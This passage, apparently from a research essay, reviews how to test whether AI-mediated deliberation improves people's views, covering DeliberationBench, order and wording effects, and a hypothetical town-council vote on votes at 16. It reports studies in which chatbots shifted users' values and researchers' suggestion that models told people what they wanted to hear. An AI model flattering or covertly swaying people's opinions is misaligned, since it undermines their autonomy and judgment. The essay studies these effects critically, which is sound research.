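The Meaning Alignment Institute, which created the moral graph, has a partial answer. Its *Our Tech* says the interview includes a check that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or settling on a value that just sounds good. Participants could also ask for changes to their cards, and 95% said that the final card, after duplicates were merged, represented them well. These safeguards are reasonable for the cards, but they don't cover the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

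Researchers could test this by reversing the stories. In the reverse of the astronomy story, the narrator follows every new interest, finishes nothing, and then discovers that practicing for an hour each evening finally makes the telescope worth owning. Suppose 70% of one random group say that the person who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser, and 60% of another random group say the same of the person who moved from curiosity to discipline. Either result alone would create an arrow. Together, they suggest a 10-point preference for curiosity and a much larger tendency to approve of any story in which someone learns a lesson.

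Klingefjord and colleagues hoped to replace the AI's stories with real ones from users' conversations, and were training a model on a new, larger moral graph when they wrote the paper. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a project to build a large "synthetic" moral graph and use it to train an open-source language model. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial with reversed or human-written stories, or used "wiser" votes to evaluate an AI-mediated deliberation.

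### DeliberationBench

Researchers can compare the changes in views with those produced by a process they trust, instead of asking people whether their views have improved. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses Deliberative Polling as the standard. Under this standard, an AI should influence a person's views roughly as taking part in a Deliberative Poll on the same topic would have.

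The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 29 concern national policy (taxes, benefits, voting and energy) and 36 concern how chatbots should behave. The study recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each person to a topic and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes, and participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation.

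For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

| | National policy | Chatbot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance each person moved | 0.94 points | 1.30 points |
| Association with the polls' shifts, after discussing the topic | *p* = .02 | *p* = .01 |
| Association with the polls' shifts, after discussing travel | *p* = .46 | *p* = .26 |
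| Change in the spread of opinion after discussing the topic | +0.11 | +0.10 |

Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but only when people had discussed the topic. The *p*-values don't measure how strong the association is, and random error in both sets of data probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

The AI conversations and the polls differed in how they affected the spread of opinion. In the polls, the standard deviation fell by 0.13 and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose and the gap between the parties barely changed (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. The rise in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = .07).

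The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants enjoyed some of them much more than others and rated GPT-5 lower than the rest on most qualities. Participants' ratings of how accurate or compelling a chatbot seems are therefore a poor guide to how it changes their views.

### Why trust a Deliberative Poll?

Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that balanced briefings, mixed groups and rival experts are a legitimate way to influence someone. Participants in the polls also learn relevant facts. And they change their minds mainly for reasons they accept, so the process respects their autonomy.

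The third reason, that opinion changes in the polls come primarily from good influences such as information, reflection and discussion, needs evidence. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state this as an assumption in their Cosmos Institute post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* Researchers are still investigating what causes those changes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), for example, separates changes in people's positions relative to one another from changes in the group's overall spread and the softening of extreme views. For one deliberation, it also links each room's transcript to the participants' surveys to study why opinions changed. If some of the change in a poll came from deference to confident speakers, an AI that produced the same change by sounding confident would get as much credit as one that produced it by giving good reasons.

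A benchmark based on the polls has their other weaknesses. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing. A different random sample might have changed its opinions differently. The polls measure opinion at the end of the event, but most of the policy shifts from the Dallas weekend had faded ten months later. Facts also change, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and several other topics.

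The more serious problem is that an AI can lower its benchmark score by improving on the polls. Suppose participants in a Deliberative Poll move towards supporting votes at 16 because their briefing repeats the claim that voting young forms a lasting habit. An AI then tells people that this claim has been corrected, and they move the other way. The AI has done better than the poll, but its score goes down. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend investigating each large divergence separately. They also say that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls and that a perfect correlation isn't the goal, but they treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning.

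Even a perfect correlation can hide a problem, because a correlation doesn't change if every shift is twice as large or half a point higher. Here are the hypothetical effects of two assistants:

| Proposal | Deliberative Poll | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes at 16 in local elections | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Election day as a holiday | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Fines for not voting | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
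| Photo ID at polling stations | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Both assistants' shifts have a correlation of 1 with the poll's. Assistant A moves people in the same direction as the poll did on every proposal, but half as far. Assistant B makes people more favourable to every proposal, including the two that became less popular in the poll. Researchers should therefore report the direction and size of each shift as well as the correlation.

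DeliberationBench is expensive to repeat for every new model, so its designers hope to use simulated participants and bring in people only when a simulation finds something unusual. They plan to check the simulations against their human data first, which will be essential. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave language models the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Discussing a logic puzzle is very different from discussing tax, but simulated participants who agree too readily would be a poor way to detect undue influence.

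The experiment also tested private conversations, not group deliberation. To evaluate a mediator like the Habermas Machine, researchers would have to have groups use it to deliberate on proposals from recent Deliberative Polls, then compare the shifts with those in the polls.

### Robustness to the model, the order and the wording

If people would have formed a different opinion after hearing the same arguments in another order, they can't say that their opinion rests on good reasons. A robustness test changes something that isn't a reason for or against a judgment and checks whether the judgment changes too. Organisers of an AI-mediated deliberation could change the model, the order of the arguments or the wording of the summary.

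As with opinion change, the test needs a baseline for how often answers change without deliberation. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) offers a way to measure this. Participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 choices. The researchers repeated six of the choices, three easy and three controversial, to see whether people answered consistently.

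A deliberation study could do the same. Suppose 200 people read a summary of the arguments about whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote, give an answer, then read the same summary and answer again two weeks later. Another 200 follow the same steps, but their second summary presents the arguments in reverse order. The first group shows how many people switch sides even when the order stays the same. If 14% of the first group and 22% of the second switch, the new order accounts for only 8 of the 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

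*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compared three models that wrote consensus proposals. ChatGPT 4.0 stayed closer to participants' initial opinions and reached agreement faster, while Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba needed four or five rounds. The choice of model can therefore affect how a group reaches agreement, but this comparison doesn't show whether the same people would have reached the same judgment with a different model.

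Models can also share a bias, which swapping one for another won't reveal. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations generated by the same models. Afterwards, everyone completed a standard questionnaire about their values.

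Compared with the fixed list, all three chatbots moved people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones. The effects were between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations and had nearly disappeared by the next task. An organiser who compared only Claude with Gemini would have found close agreement and might have called the result robust. Comparing them with the fixed list revealed the shift they shared. Participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict who had shifted, so asking them whether the AI had influenced them would probably not have detected it.

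Designers already know that the order of opinions in a prompt can affect what a model writes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that researchers in a 2023 British experiment on consensus statements shuffled the opinions in each prompt about 20 times, turning 301 prompts into 6,020. Shuffling reduces the influence of any single order on the data, but it doesn't test whether participants would have reached a different judgment if the machine had put a different participant's opinion first.

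A summary can accurately describe the same group as "divided" or as "mostly confident". *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) tested whether such information affects people's judgments of 135 real-life dilemmas. Participants gave a verdict, then saw how controversial the dilemma was, how certain other people were, both or neither, and gave a final verdict. The paper concludes that both kinds of information shape moral judgments. A mediator may therefore influence people just by reporting how the group is split, before it presents any arguments.

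Each of these studies tests part of the problem. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that varies the model, the order and the summary in an AI-mediated deliberation and compares participants' final value judgments.

Researchers who run such a test should first check whether the versions contain the same facts and arguments, because a group that hears about the corrected research on voting habits ought to judge differently from one that doesn't. If the versions match, any difference in the result is a problem.

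### Would people still endorse the judgment if they knew?

Another test is to show people how the AI shaped their judgment and ask whether they still hold it. If Dev learns that the mediator placed Carla's argument first because it predicted he would like it, he may feel manipulated and go back to his old view. Or he may reread the argument and decide it is still good.

The closest evidence comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two studies with 2,582 participants. As participants wrote about public issues, an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side, and participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The Transmitter reports that most participants called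 the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference.

Those participants kept their new attitudes after learning about the bias, so in a sense they passed the test. But the researchers had deliberately made the AI one-sided, which suggests the test is too easy in this form. People who are told only that the AI was biased don't learn which of their thoughts came from it or what it left out. The participants may have kept their new attitudes because they reconsidered them and found them sound, or because they had nothing specific to reconsider.

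In a more demanding version, participants would read the draft the mediator gave them next to one that started with the opposing argument, along with any arguments the mediator omitted. They would then rate the question again. For comparison, a second group should read the same draft twice.

Re-endorsement also depends on people's current values, which the AI may have changed. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated them again about two weeks after talking to a chatbot. Someone whose standards have shifted will judge that shift by their new standards. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people beforehand which kinds of influence they would object to, then checking the AI's behaviour against their answers.

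### A case in which the tests disagree

Suppose a town council wants to know whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote in its elections. It brings together 200 residents in 40 groups of five, each with an AI mediator. At the start, most of the residents think voters should know enough about politics to choose well. By the end, many have adopted a different value, that people who will live with a decision should have a say in it. Average support for lowering the voting age rises from 4.0 to 4.8 on the seven-point scale.

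The council has randomly assigned half the groups to one model and half to another. Within each half, it has varied whether the mediator's drafts begin with the argument about having a stake or the argument about knowledge.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' own judgment | 150 of 200 say the new value is wiser than the old one | Pass |
| Deliberative Poll on the same proposal | Support fell from 4.1 to 3.7 | Fail |
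| Another model | Support rose by 0.85 with one and 0.75 with the other | Pass |
| Another order | Support rose by 1.3 with the stake argument first and 0.3 with the knowledge argument first | Fail |

Three-quarters of the residents see the change as an improvement by their own standards. This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in support, because someone can support a proposal without thinking that their values have improved. But the mediator may have worded the new value more attractively than the old one, so the council should ask some residents to compare the two in the words they used themselves.

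Failing the comparison with the poll means only that the AI and the poll moved people in opposite directions. To find out which did better, the council has to read the poll's briefing. If the briefing never mentioned that young people live longest with the council's decisions, the AI groups considered a reason that was missing from the poll. If the poll's experts presented evidence about 16-year-olds' political knowledge and the mediator left it out, there is more reason to trust the poll's result.

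The two models gave similar results, which rules out a large effect peculiar to either one. With 100 people per model, a standard deviation of 1.5 and a within-group correlation of 0.2, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 0.56 points, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Both models might also be biased towards the stake argument. Running a few groups with a human mediator would help to check for this shared bias.

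The effect of order is the most damaging result. The gap of 1.0 is well outside the same margin, and no resident would give the order in which they read the arguments as a reason for supporting votes at 16. So the council can't treat the full rise of 0.8 as the residents' considered view, even though most of them believe their values have improved.

The council then shows everyone both drafts, explains how they differ, and asks for a new rating. Suppose average support is now 4.4 in both halves. Support has fallen by 0.9 among those who read the stake argument first and has barely changed among the others. The council has much better grounds for reporting a rise of 0.4 than one of 0.8, because the smaller rise doesn't depend on which draft people saw first. If the two halves had stayed at 5.3 and 4.3, the order of two paragraphs would have produced two different public opinions, and the council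 would have had no good reason to choose either.
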